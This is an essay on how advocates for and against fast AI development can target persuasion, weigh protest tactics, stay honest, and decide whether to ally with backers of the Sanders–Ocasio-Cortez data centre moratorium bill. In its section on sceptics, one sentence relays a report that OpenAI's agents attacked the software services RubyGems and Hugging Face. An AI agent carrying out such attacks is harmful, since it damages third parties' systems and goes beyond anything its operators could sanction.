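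Like a dictator, an AI company depends on people who could refuse to cooperate, including its engineers, lenders, chip suppliers and local officials, but the comparison has limits.

Brian Martin, an Australian social scientist, argued in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* (1989) that Sharp divides the world too neatly into rulers and subjects. This division fits a dictatorship better than capitalism or a bureaucracy, where jobs, pensions and routines tie people into a system and no single ruler gives the orders. For example, an engineer whose pension fund buys AI shares every month hasn't meaningfully consented to AI development.

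Johan Galtung, a Norwegian peace researcher, argued that refusal has little force when the powerful don't need the people who refuse, for example because they can use substitutes. He suggested working through a chain of intermediaries, each with some influence over the next, that ends with somebody the powerful do need. A resident who never uses a chatbot can't deprive an AI company of anything, but she votes for county supervisors, whose permission the company needs. For an ordinary person, choosing the right intermediary will usually matter more than refusing personally.

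### When one person makes the difference

Many people will act only if others do. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square who might riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before he joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, another has 1, and so on up to 99.

The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 now sees one rioter and joins. That makes two, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and the process continues until all 100 are rioting.

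If a single threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows because nobody now has a threshold of 1. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, yet a reporter would describe the original crowd as a mob and the changed one as peaceful people with one troublemaker among them.

We can therefore learn little from opinion polls about when a group will act. Hubinger and another senior Anthropic researcher publicly agreed with much of what Coxon said when he resigned, but they stayed. We don't know whether either would leave if ten colleagues did, or two hundred, and they may not know themselves.

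A conditional pledge could help. Suppose each person in the second crowd tells a trusted organiser, "I'll act if at least this many others do", and the organiser waits until everyone's condition can be met at once. If all 100 act together, each has 99 companions, which is enough even for the person with the highest threshold, so the whole crowd acts without anyone having changed their mind. An advocate of caution inside an AI company might get further by asking colleagues for such pledges than by asking any one of them to resign alone. The same approach would work for residents who don't want to be the only objector at a hearing.

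In real life, people can miscount, break their promises or change their thresholds when they learn who else has signed. A company can also stop a chain reaction by winning over one early signer, perhaps with a pay rise.

### How large a committed minority has to be

Damon Centola, a sociologist, and his colleagues tested something similar in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people up and showed both partners the same photograph of a stranger. Each partner suggested a name for the stranger. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name.

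The researchers then sent in confederates who stubbornly used a different name. When the confederates made up less than about a quarter of a group, the others kept the old name. When they made up a quarter or more, nearly everyone else usually switched. In one case, a single extra confederate made the difference between a group keeping the old name and switching.

The 25% threshold doesn't mean that campaigners have already won, even though 38% of Americans are very concerned about AI and human survival. The confederates used the new name in every round, whatever the consequences, while a person who answers a pollster hasn't committed to anything. The players also had no reason to prefer one name to another, apart from wanting to match. An AI researcher has a salary and shares at stake, so a quarter of her team probably wouldn't be enough to make her stop.

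The result applies better to norms that people can follow without giving up much. Whether it is embarrassing to mention safety in a meeting, or normal to ask a recruiter about it, depends largely on what colleagues seem to expect. A quarter of a team might change everyone's behaviour on such norms by persisting. This is close to what Grace hoped for when she wrote about people who follow a norm without believing in it.

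### Scoring three people

A campaigner with one free evening can compare the people she might approach by multiplying three numbers:

score = chance of changing the person × effect if changed × share not replaced

Below are three people an advocate of caution might consider approaching, with invented numbers. The effect is the delay to the whole race if nobody made up for the person's change. The last number is how much of that delay remains after substitution.

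| Person | What the advocate wants | Chance | Effect if changed | Share not replaced | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory researcher | That she stop training more capable models | 2% | 2,400 minutes later | 50% | +24 minutes |
| Resident | That she speak at a zoning hearing | 10% | 20 minutes later | 10% | +0.2 minutes |
| Sceptical investor | That he take the technology's power seriously | 10% | 500 minutes sooner | 10% | −5 minutes |

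The researcher has rare skills, so her departure would delay the race by 40 hours if nobody replaced her. She likes her job, and a stranger has only a 2% chance of persuading her to leave.

The 20 minutes for the resident is a 1% chance of changing the board's decision, multiplied by the 2,000 minutes that losing the project would delay the race if the developer couldn't build elsewhere. The developer usually can, so only a tenth of the delay remains. The 10% chance that she turns up is well below what residents' stated intentions in polls would suggest.

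The researcher scores 120 times as high as the resident, but she also takes longer to approach. If trying to persuade her takes 20 hours of conversation over several months, the advocate gains 1.2 minutes of delay for each hour of work. A call to the resident takes five minutes, so an hour of calls gains 2.4 minutes. This ranking depends on the 2% chance of persuading the researcher. If she already had doubts and the chance were 10%, an hour spent with her would gain 6 minutes.

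So it makes sense to look for people who are already close to acting. The score also ignores thresholds. Ten speakers at a hearing may have more than ten times the effect of one, if the board can ignore a single speaker, while the hundredth probably adds very little. Any approach can also backfire. A campaigner who lectures the researcher might make her more attached to her employer, and we should subtract that risk from the score.

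### Why the investor's score is negative

The sceptical investor does not invest in builders, which is what an advocate of caution would want, though the advocate thinks his reason is mistaken. A warning might prompt him to invest, which is a small attention hazard. In the example, his money would bring AI forward by 500 minutes if nobody else could supply it. Other investors can supply nearly all of it, so the speed-up is only 50 minutes. With a one-in-ten chance that he invests, warning him brings AI forward by an expected 5 minutes (−5).

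He might respond to the warning by supporting caution instead. Suppose that he would then pay for a campaign that delays the race by 200 minutes. If a share *r* of investors like him respond in this way and the rest invest, the approach breaks even when

200 × *r* = 50 × (1 − *r*), so *r* = 0.2

The advocate should talk to an investor if more than one in five such investors would turn to caution as a result. Nobody knows the real share, but an investor's past behaviour gives some idea of how he would respond. One who has sold tobacco shares on principle is a better prospect than one who boasts of having spotted Nvidia early.

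A sceptical legislator is a safer person to approach, since his vote matters far more than any shares he might buy.

### What field experiments found about persuasion

The 2% and 10% above are guesses, but political scientists have measured how often contact with a campaign changes people's minds. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in which American campaigns contacted randomly chosen voters through visits, calls, letters or advertising. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Some early contact changed opinions at first, but the effect faded by election day.

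Persuasion worked better in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party. With a fixed budget, a campaigner on either side of the AI dispute should therefore expect more from a local vote on a data centre than from advertisements about a congressional candidate who favours regulation. That advantage could disappear if opinions on AI come to follow party lines. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious in September. But opposition to local data centres has so far risen in both parties, by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans between the two Annenberg surveys.

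Longer conversations can have small but lasting effects. In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), Kalla and Broockman reported three experiments in which 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 voters about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. In the immigration experiment, some canvassers only made arguments, and they had no detectable effect. Others also asked voters about their own experiences, listened without judging the answers, and told a story in return. Those conversations reduced hostile attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, and the effect lasted at least four months. The effects in the other two experiments were 0.08 and 0.04 standard deviations.

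On a question that divides people evenly, a shift of 0.08 standard deviations moves about three people in a hundred to the other side. That is worthwhile for a campaign with hundreds of volunteers, but it gives one person little chance of persuading a particular relative. The topics were also groups of people whom voters could learn to sympathise with. The method may work poorly for AI because data centres and training runs have no life stories to sympathise with, although a canvasser could still ask people how AI has affected their work.

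When people disagree, these results support asking about their own experience before offering an argument. The results also support requesting a specific action from people who already agree, because this doesn't require them to change their minds.

### What protests do to bystanders

*The activist's dilemma* (2020), by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reports six experiments on how onlookers respond to protest. People learned about protests that were either moderate or extreme, meaning harmful or very disruptive, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. The movements ranged from animal rights to opposition to abortion. Extreme tactics reduced people's support for the movement and, in five of the six experiments, for its cause. This was largely true whatever their politics. People also found it harder to identify with protesters who used extreme tactics.

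The participants mostly gave a first reaction to a protest they had read about or watched. A legislator or company facing a real blockade may give way even if the public disapproves. Publicity may also help a movement that nobody has heard of, but AI is already well known. Advocates of caution who mainly want to win over bystanders should therefore avoid blocking highways.

A movement can still benefit from members who ignore this advice. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested the effect of a radical flank, a faction more extreme than the rest of its movement. In two experiments with 2,772 people, radical tactics by one faction increased support for a more moderate faction, apparently because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. Radical demands alone didn't have this effect.

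Markus Ostarek and colleagues found something similar outside the laboratory, in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil blocked a London motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much milder group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. Other events could have caused some of the rise, because there was no comparison group that couldn't have heard about the blockade. But people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

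These findings are compatible with Feinberg's, because an extreme group can lose support while a moderate group in the same movement gains some. But this radical flank effect is a weak reason for someone to join a blockade, since the gain is under three points, goes to the moderate group, and depends on such a group existing.

Ordinary marches are much less disruptive than blockades, but people may still struggle to identify with the marchers. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) is a first-time protester's account of a march in February. The protester expects superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it, is otherwise fairly optimistic about AI, and came away with mixed feelings. If someone that worried can feel out of place at a march, a neutral onlooker may feel even more so.

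### Messages about AI itself

There is much less evidence on AI than on elections or climate protests. The most useful test is by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms, or about its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. In every group, people worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe.

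The experiments therefore don't support some critics' claim that talk of extinction crowds out other problems, at least among ordinary readers. The claim could still be true of legislators, who have limited time for hearings. The experiments measured how concerned people were shortly after reading a few headlines, not whether they would attend a meeting or turn down a job as a result.

People who have already studied the subject are harder to persuade. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with excellent records, and had them discuss the question for about two months. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had changed its estimate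 much, but the discussion helped identify where they disagreed, including on how quickly AI would change the world.

*AI scares and changing public beliefs*, an informal essay by someone who has researched cognitive biases, describes the same difference from personal experience. The writer found it surprisingly easy to convince laypeople that AI could be dangerous and very difficult to convince machine-learning experts. Being forceful with the experts made things worse. In a calmer conversation, a friend who had worked at DeepMind turned out to accept the danger in principle but think the technology was at least 30 years away.

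That sort of discovery may be the most a campaigner can expect from an argument with an informed sceptic, but it can still lead to agreement on rules. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is 30 years away might agree now to rules that would apply only once models reached a stated ability, because he would expect the rules to have no effect for decades.

### Whether it is honest to leave someone alone

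A campaigner who avoids the sceptical investor leaves him believing something she thinks is false, but she isn't lying to him. Nobody has a duty to correct every stranger's opinion of AI, and she has only one free evening. She would be lying if she told him that AI is a passing fad when she expects it to transform the world, and evading a direct question would come close to lying.

Her reason for avoiding him is still uncomfortable. She is withholding a warning because of what he might do with it, even though he has as much reason as anyone to want to know about a danger to his own life. A reasonable test is whether she could explain her choice to him later without embarrassment. She could say "I thought other people were more likely to help" if that was true, but "I was glad that you were wrong" would be harder to say to his face. Silence also gains her very little, because her public warnings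 will reach him anyway. She can reasonably spend her evening on somebody else, but she shouldn't make her public statements vaguer to keep investors from learning about the danger.

Honesty also matters when a campaigner talks to people who agree to help. In the Verasight survey, 59% of people said they would think about energy or water prices when judging a local data centre, while 37% would think about AI changing society for the worse. A campaigner who fears extinction may be tempted to talk only about electricity bills and not mention that fear.

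Nate Soares argued against this habit in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). Soares, who wrote a book with Yudkowsky warning that superhuman AI would kill everyone, thinks people notice when the proposed remedy doesn't match the fear. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that would roughly have required AI companies to file annual safety reports before the governor vetoed it. Soares had wanted its drafters to be explicit about extinction. He argued that people who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports, and that politicians therefore took the bill for an attempt to protect established companies.

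Someone who helped draft the bill concluded the opposite, that a slightly milder version might have become law. Soares admits that the veto doesn't settle the matter. He also cites the response to the book, which he and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals to endorse. Five praised it strongly. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, so this praise is weak evidence of how a typical legislator reacts to blunt warnings.

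A commenter on his essay sensibly added that people dislike hearing a contested claim presented as obvious, because it suggests that the speaker thinks they are stupid or hasn't noticed that they disagree. The speaker can state the claim plainly and still admit that it needs an argument. This fits the canvassing experiments, in which respect for the listener seemed to matter more than the arguments.

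At a zoning hearing, the campaigner can talk about traffic in good conscience, provided that what she says is true, because traffic is what the board has the power to consider. Her water figures should also be accurate, even if false ones would persuade the board. If a neighbour asks why she cares so much about one building, she should mention the AI.

### The same choices for an advocate of speed

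Someone who wants AI sooner can use the same scoring rule with the signs reversed. The researcher is worth keeping, and the investor is worth persuading. The resident is usually best left alone, because builders already benefit from her silence. Approaching her would gain little and could backfire by annoying her.

Advocates of speed lose more time if hostility turns a bystander into an opponent than if she stays indifferent. In the example, a resident who stays at home causes no delay, while one who speaks at the hearing delays the builders by 2 minutes on average, after substitution. The engineer who ignores a recruiter already causes some delay, but hostility can multiply it. Suppose that her absence delays the race by 50 minutes after substitution. If someone from the company mocks her doubts in public, and she then talks two equally good colleagues out of joining, the delay grows to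 150 minutes.

Advocates of speed should be especially wary of drawing attention to data centres in a county where they are not yet a public issue. In the Verasight survey, people were about three times as likely to say they would contact an official against a data centre as in favour of one, and the ratio was about the same for speaking at a meeting. A publicity campaign that made everyone equally keen to take part would therefore produce about three opponents for each supporter. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, reported that the share of people who thought data centres mostly bad for the quality of life nearby rose from 30% to 49% between January and August. Many people were still unsure or knew little about data centres, so many bystanders could still turn against them.

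When they do have to speak, they would do better to address residents' costs than to praise the project. In the Verasight survey, 27% of people would think about new jobs and 27% about tax revenue, while more than twice as many would think about prices. Microsoft's promise to protect residents from higher electricity bills therefore addresses their concerns better than a speech about jobs would.

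Advocates of speed who talk about medical cures start with a sympathetic audience. In the Annenberg surveys, 57% of Americans expected AI to be good for medical research and 16% expected it to be bad. In the other 12 areas surveyed, including jobs, education and children's safety, more people expected harm than benefit. Likening critics to negative forces, as Trump did in September, insults many of his own supporters, since 54% of Republicans also think AI is developing too fast.

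## Deciding whether to ally with people who object for other reasons

In October 2025 the environmental group Food & Water Watch called for a national moratorium on new data centres. Its policy director told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most people dismissed the idea without considering it. Thirteen months later the group hosted a press conference outside the US Capitol, where members of Congress made the same demand and complained about energy prices, dirty air and dirty water.

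An advocate of caution who fears superintelligence might welcome such a moratorium too. But an organisation, unlike a single resident at a hearing, has its own programme and can make its own deals, so the advocate has to decide how closely to work with it.

### Four ways to treat such a group

Small groups can gain numbers by joining a formal coalition, in which groups agree on a platform and campaign for it together. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* reports that about 200 people attended a San Francisco march in March 2026, then the largest AI safety protest in American history. Hundreds had turned up to one planning meeting about a data centre in Howell Township, Michigan, a community of around 8,000. But each partner in a coalition has to answer for what the others say. PauseAI organised its February march in Britain with a left-leaning group called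 Pull the Plug, and one protester who feared extinction thought most of the speeches were "frankly dumb".

Groups can also campaign separately for the same measure, each giving its own reasons. In 2024 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, the California AI safety bill, though its members' main concern about AI was their jobs. In such an arrangement, no group has to defend another's argument, but none has promised to refuse a compromise.

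Friendly distance, which means neither joining the other group nor attacking it, suits groups that are rivals elsewhere. In a North Carolina primary in March, for example, Sanders endorsed the challenger to Representative Valerie Foushee, while a campaign group led by an AI safety advocate backed Foushee, who narrowly won. Keeping a distance takes little effort, but the advocate has no say in what the other group asks for.

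The last option is to disagree openly, which makes sense if the measure would do harm or if legislators would take silence as support. The drawback is that builders will quote the criticism to argue against every other restriction.

### What the moratorium bill would do

On 25 March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that would stop companies building or upgrading AI data centres anywhere in the country. It covers sites of any size that a company uses to develop or run AI models "at scale". It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that either use liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack.

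Work could resume only after Congress had passed laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they don't threaten people's health, civil rights or "the future of humanity";
- workers share in the gains from AI, with policies to prevent job losses;
- new data centres don't raise electricity bills or harm the environment, take no subsidies, create union jobs, and need the consent of the communities they affect.

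One of those laws would also have to explicitly end the moratorium. Meanwhile, the government would ban exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI to any country without comparable laws.

The sponsors justify the bill mostly by quoting people who build AI. Only one of the ten warnings at the start of the bill concerns a data centre's use of electricity. Another is AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes us out. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026), Sanders objected to letting a few billionaires decide humanity's future, and Ocasio-Cortez mentioned surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills.

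Supporters of a pause on building AI data centers have different reasons for wanting one. The Rachel Carson Council's *Tell Congress to Pause Reckless AI Data Center Expansion* mentions power grids, utility bills, water and fossil fuels, but not human extinction. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* reports that more than 200 environmental groups want a national moratorium. The institute wants one too, although it blames the people most vocal about extinction for speeding up the industry.

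The Associated Press judged that Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders's bill to impose a moratorium on AI data centers was unlikely to advance in either chamber (PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine Democratic co-sponsors (Broadband Breakfast, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The bill's chances have improved since the Democrats won both chambers in November, but President Trump could still veto it.

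### Whether it would slow AI

Some people who fear superintelligence opposed the bill from the start. They argued that existing data centres would keep running, that companies would put their money into better algorithms, and that even a year-long freeze might delay the best models by only months.

Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, make a similar case for ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. They argue that better algorithms can substitute for datacenters, citing an estimate that training GPT-2 once cost about $43,000 and that training an equivalent model now costs about $73. Part of that saving comes from better chips, so the comparison overstates what algorithms alone can do. But Kaplan's account of how Anthropic's models improved supports the general point.

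The estimate of "some months" is about right for a one-year freeze. The freeze would delay progress by about four months if computing power drives a third of progress and algorithms improve regardless, and by up to a year if research on algorithms stalls too. However, the bill has no end date. It would also stop companies upgrading their existing data centres, and because it doesn't define upgrading, this may include replacing old chips with new ones. The prediction of a small effect therefore depends on Congress lifting the moratorium quickly, which is a reasonable forecast but can't be checked yet.

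Another weakness is in the bill's first condition, which requires approval before a company releases a product. A company could train a dangerous system and use it internally without releasing it, so Congress could meet every condition in the bill without addressing ControlAI's main fear.

Leahy and Alfour want countries to prohibit superintelligence by treaty and inspect one another's compliance. The obligations would begin only once enough countries had joined. Until then, Leahy and Alfour would leave American data centres alone. They regard a ban by one country as "unilateral disarmament" because the same computers also serve the armed forces and science. Their treaty would still have to monitor data centres, and they suggest export controls on countries that build very large ones. They therefore disagree with Sanders mostly about whether the United States should stop before other countries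 do.

### Whether builders would go abroad

In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge cites Singapore, which paused new data centres between 2019 and 2022. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have since committed billions to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Leahy and Alfour expect American companies to move to places like the United Arab Emirates.

Unlike Singapore's pause, the Sanders bill includes an export ban. Probably no country has laws like those the bill demands, so the ban would at first cover nearly every country, including American allies. Leahy and Alfour don't discuss the export ban. If the government enforced it, American companies couldn't simply ship their chips to Abu Dhabi, and China, whose best-known models were trained mainly on American chips, would lose access to new ones. The friction would be much less one-sided than critics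 of a domestic ban assume.

Purser does discuss the export ban and has a better objection. The ban would make foreign governments adopt American priorities on union jobs and subsidies to get chips, and in the long run it would encourage them to make their own. American control over chips is declining, and she would rather use it to get an agreement about safety. The speed of that decline matters a lot here, and people can track it by watching how many advanced chips Chinese factories produce.

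### Whether it gives anyone leverage

Many supporters see the moratorium as something to bargain with. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) calls it "the only leverage we have" to win democratic control of AI. The organiser Astra Taylor argues in Democracy Now!'s *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance* that ordinary people can't buy influence in Washington but can obstruct a building the companies badly want. An advocate of caution could hope to trade permission to build for safety rules.

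So far, local resistance has mostly won concessions on electricity, such as Microsoft's promise to protect residents' bills. By September the House had overwhelmingly passed a bill that would make state regulators consider whether data centres should bear their own electricity costs, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) describes a New York executive order that paused state environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year and told the state's environmental department to look for rules on how data centres operate. None of these measures affects how a company tests its models.

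The conditions in the federal bill also bind Congress less than they appear to, because any later Congress could lift the moratorium by an ordinary law without meeting any of them. The leverage would last only as long as enough legislators kept insisting on safety rules, and those who joined because of electricity bills might not.

### What a focus on buildings leaves out

Holly Buck, a professor of environment and sustainability, opposes the bill from the left in Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*. She thinks a moratorium would concentrate wealth further and push environmental harm onto countries with weaker protections, and she would instead regulate AI as a public utility. Her first prediction is plausible because companies that already own data centres would own something scarce. If a large state imposed a moratorium and rents for computing power then rose, that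 would support it. The export ban makes her second prediction less likely, at least for American chips.

In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) suspect that AI companies would rather the public focused on data centres than on the companies' plans to take over whole industries and influence elections. They say opposition works best against speculative projects, while well-funded ones get through. In Saline Township, Michigan, a town of 3,000, officials voted against a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle, but the developers sued and got a settlement that let them build.

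Schneier and Sanders's claim about speculative projects agrees with SemiAnalysis's evidence. It is harder to establish whether data centres distract legislators from other AI issues. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has sponsored bills on data centres and investigated OpenAI, so at least one legislator has worked on both. The essay also shows how much allies can differ. Schneier and Sanders call AI companies' talk of safety mostly marketing, and they favour publicly controlled AI, which might need its own data centres.

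Purser objects that the bill tries to solve too many problems at once, calling it a "progressive policy grab bag". Omaar, in *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Add Up*, accuses the sponsors of choosing the moratorium first and then collecting fears to support it. We can't check which came first, but narrower laws could address most of the fears. A rule on electricity prices could address fears about electricity bills, and compulsory testing could address fears about dangerous models. A reader of Purser's article replied that the breadth was useful, because people who supported the bill for environmental reasons would hear about AI risk from someone who took their own worries seriously.

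### Whether it would tie AI safety to one party

Critics who fear superintelligence also worried that the bill would make AI safety look like left-wing environmentalism, and so make later laws harder to pass. The New Republic's *What Bernie and AOC Get Wrong About Data Centers* supports a moratorium but expresses some of the same concern. Local campaigns unite farmers and progressives around the principle that people who live with a decision should make it, and language about redistribution and climate justice might drive the farmers away.

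Politicians in both parties support restricting data centres. Merino (2026), in *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium*, reported that Hawley backed a federal moratorium a week after the midterms. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) adds that Roger Marshall, a Republican senator from Kansas, supports local moratoriums. According to Merino's report, as reproduced in VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley*, Hawley wants the moratorium only until Congress guarantees that electricity rates won't rise. Republicans have come to support the policy without adopting the bill's conditions on AI safety.

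The charge that the environmental claims are weak is partly fair. Understanding AI considers worries about water greatly exaggerated, since data centres use little compared with farms and factories, but accepts that customers sometimes pay for the power lines that data centres need. Purser notes that Sanders put the environment first and AI safety last when he argued for a moratorium. A February statement from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, does start with land, water and electricity. But the bill itself starts with AI's dangers and mentions water only in a list of things the government must report on.

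### Choosing an option for this bill

Suppose, with invented numbers, that joining a formal coalition raises the chance of a national moratorium from 2% to 10%. In a share *s* of those extra cases, Congress keeps the moratorium until it has passed a strong law on AI safety. Suppose also that looking partisan takes 2 percentage points off the chance of passing such a law separately. Joining breaks even when

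8 × *s* = 2, so *s* = 0.25

The advocate should join only if the chance that the moratorium would last until the safety law is more than one in four. Hawley's version would make that chance close to zero. An advocate who values the delay for its own sake can accept a lower chance.

A separate campaign seems best. An advocate of caution can support federal review, ask the sponsors to extend it to training and internal use, and leave the water issue to others. If the sponsors refuse, she can stay on good terms with them without joining their campaign. Open disagreement makes more sense for ControlAI, because a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate vote and one party is very unlikely to hold that many seats.

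Advocates of speed can also find unexpected allies. Purser reports that the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, recently supported a nuclear project for the first time, a plant that would power a data centre.

### Sceptics as allies

Unlike critics of data centres, sceptics reject the premise of the worried advocate's case. *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (Salvaggio, 2025) argues that the debate needs them anyway. Salvaggio, an artist and researcher who studies how AI systems fail, compares going to a conference on AGI to attending a service of somebody else's faith, and he found the people there sincere.

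Salvaggio worries that if experts keep saying superhuman AI is six to ten years away, officials may trust today's unreliable systems with jobs they can't do. He also thinks that describing a failure as a machine's deception hides the roles of the company that designed the machine and the manager who chose to use it, and that people in AI policy avoid discussing corporate power because they try to sound apolitical. He would rather they studied the Chevrolet Corvair, a car whose design advanced faster than its safety and led to changes in how manufacturers built cars.

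Part of Salvaggio's argument has aged badly. He called the evidence for a path to AGI flimsy and attributed many apparent improvements to presentation. Less than a year later, Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, relayed a report that OpenAI's agents had attacked two software services, RubyGems and Hugging Face. Better presentation can't explain those attacks. But his question about responsibility still applies, because OpenAI should answer for them whether or not its agents are a step towards superintelligence.

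A sceptic and a worried advocate can both ask for liability, independent testing and public reports of accidents, but they can't campaign together for a treaty against superintelligence if the sceptic thinks there is nothing to prohibit. A sceptic is also a good reviewer of the advocate's claims before publication, since he will object to the weak ones.

### The quarrel over present harms and extinction

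Critics of extinction warnings often say that the warnings distract from harm that AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes a 2023 *Nature* editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Wimbish and Dayen called the reaction to Coxon's resignation "mass panic". They preferred to use existing laws, and suspected that AI companies wanted a slowdown because the companies were spending money so quickly. The labour journalist Brian Merchant told Understanding AI that Sanders's talk of extinction was "alienating" to some people on the labour left.

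The claim that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms is one of the few in this dispute that researchers have tested. Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments in 2024, the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 3,000 people split between Britain and the United States, and the third with 4,800 Americans. Each participant read five headlines on a single theme (catastrophe, present harms or benefits), except for a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ.

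Headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the second rise was not significant after correction for multiple tests. If the headlines had distracted people from present harms, those ratings should have fallen.

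One result hinted at distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after the same correction (*p* = 0.051). This didn't recur in the larger third experiment, where the estimate was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been chance. Participants in the third experiment also thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe, but rated the impact of the two about equally.

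*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the study to argue that one worry about AI seldom displaces another. The study's results fit that claim, but a legislator or union with limited time may still have to choose which worry to address.

Talking about present harms may also be a better way to get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages centred on extinction haven't produced lasting public campaigns, and that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Salvaggio thinks extinction has been more persuasive to lawmakers and journalists. Both could be right, since they describe different audiences, and in that case each camp could help the other reach people it has trouble persuading.

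### How an alliance goes wrong

An ally may drop out once it gets what it wants. The musicians' union ended its recording ban when it got its money, and a group that objects to electricity bills is likely to stop when somebody caps them. This nearly happened in 2026, when Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, proposed making technology companies pay for the power plants and lines they need. Trump said he would have signed the bill, but *Senate Democrat blocks data center electricity costs bill* (Weaver, 2026) reports that a single Democrat stopped it in September. Reviving the bill would be one of the best ways for an advocate of speed to split the opposition.

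An early sign of what an ally objects to is what it says would satisfy it, which Hawley's spokesperson has already stated. Another is what it doesn't oppose. Understanding AI notes that factories making servers and electrical gear for data centres face almost no opposition, which suggests that many residents object to having a data centre nearby rather than to AI.

A second danger is that the advocate repeats claims she doesn't believe. At the Howell Township meeting, almost two-thirds of the speakers mentioned water, and an advocate who thinks the water problem is minor will feel some pressure to agree with them. *Why not take the AI fight to the ground* doesn't consider a data centre moratorium good policy, but would tolerate parts of one in return for a clause about untested AI models, even in a county ordinance that the county might have no power to enforce. Trading support for a clause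 is ordinary politics if everyone knows about the trade, but it becomes dishonest if the advocate tells voters that the data centre will drain their wells when she doesn't believe it.

Advocates who have slipped into this usually tell different audiences different things. An advocate can check by asking whether she would repeat her township speech in front of an engineer who knows how much water the cooling system uses. If she wouldn't, a hostile reporter will eventually take her claims to such an engineer, and she will lose credibility on AI as well as on water.

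An issue can also become partisan without anyone intending it. The warning signs are a bill whose sponsors all belong to one party, legislators who vote against a measure they supported when their own side proposed it, and a widening gap between the parties in polls. The Sanders bill shows the first sign. The polls are mixed. Opposition to local data centres has risen in both parties, but Democrats are much more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks very serious. Recruiting a sponsor from the other party early is probably the easiest precaution, even if it means dropping a few clauses from the bill.

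### When an alliance is worth having

- The shared measure would help the advocate's cause even if the ally left the day after it passed.
- The ally brings something the advocate lacks, such as votes in another party or people who will attend hearings.
- Each side can give its own reasons in public and decline to repeat the other's.
- Both have said in advance which compromise they would accept, and the advocate can live with the ally's answer.
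- Working together doesn't cost the advocate people she needs more, such as the senators whose votes a treaty would require.
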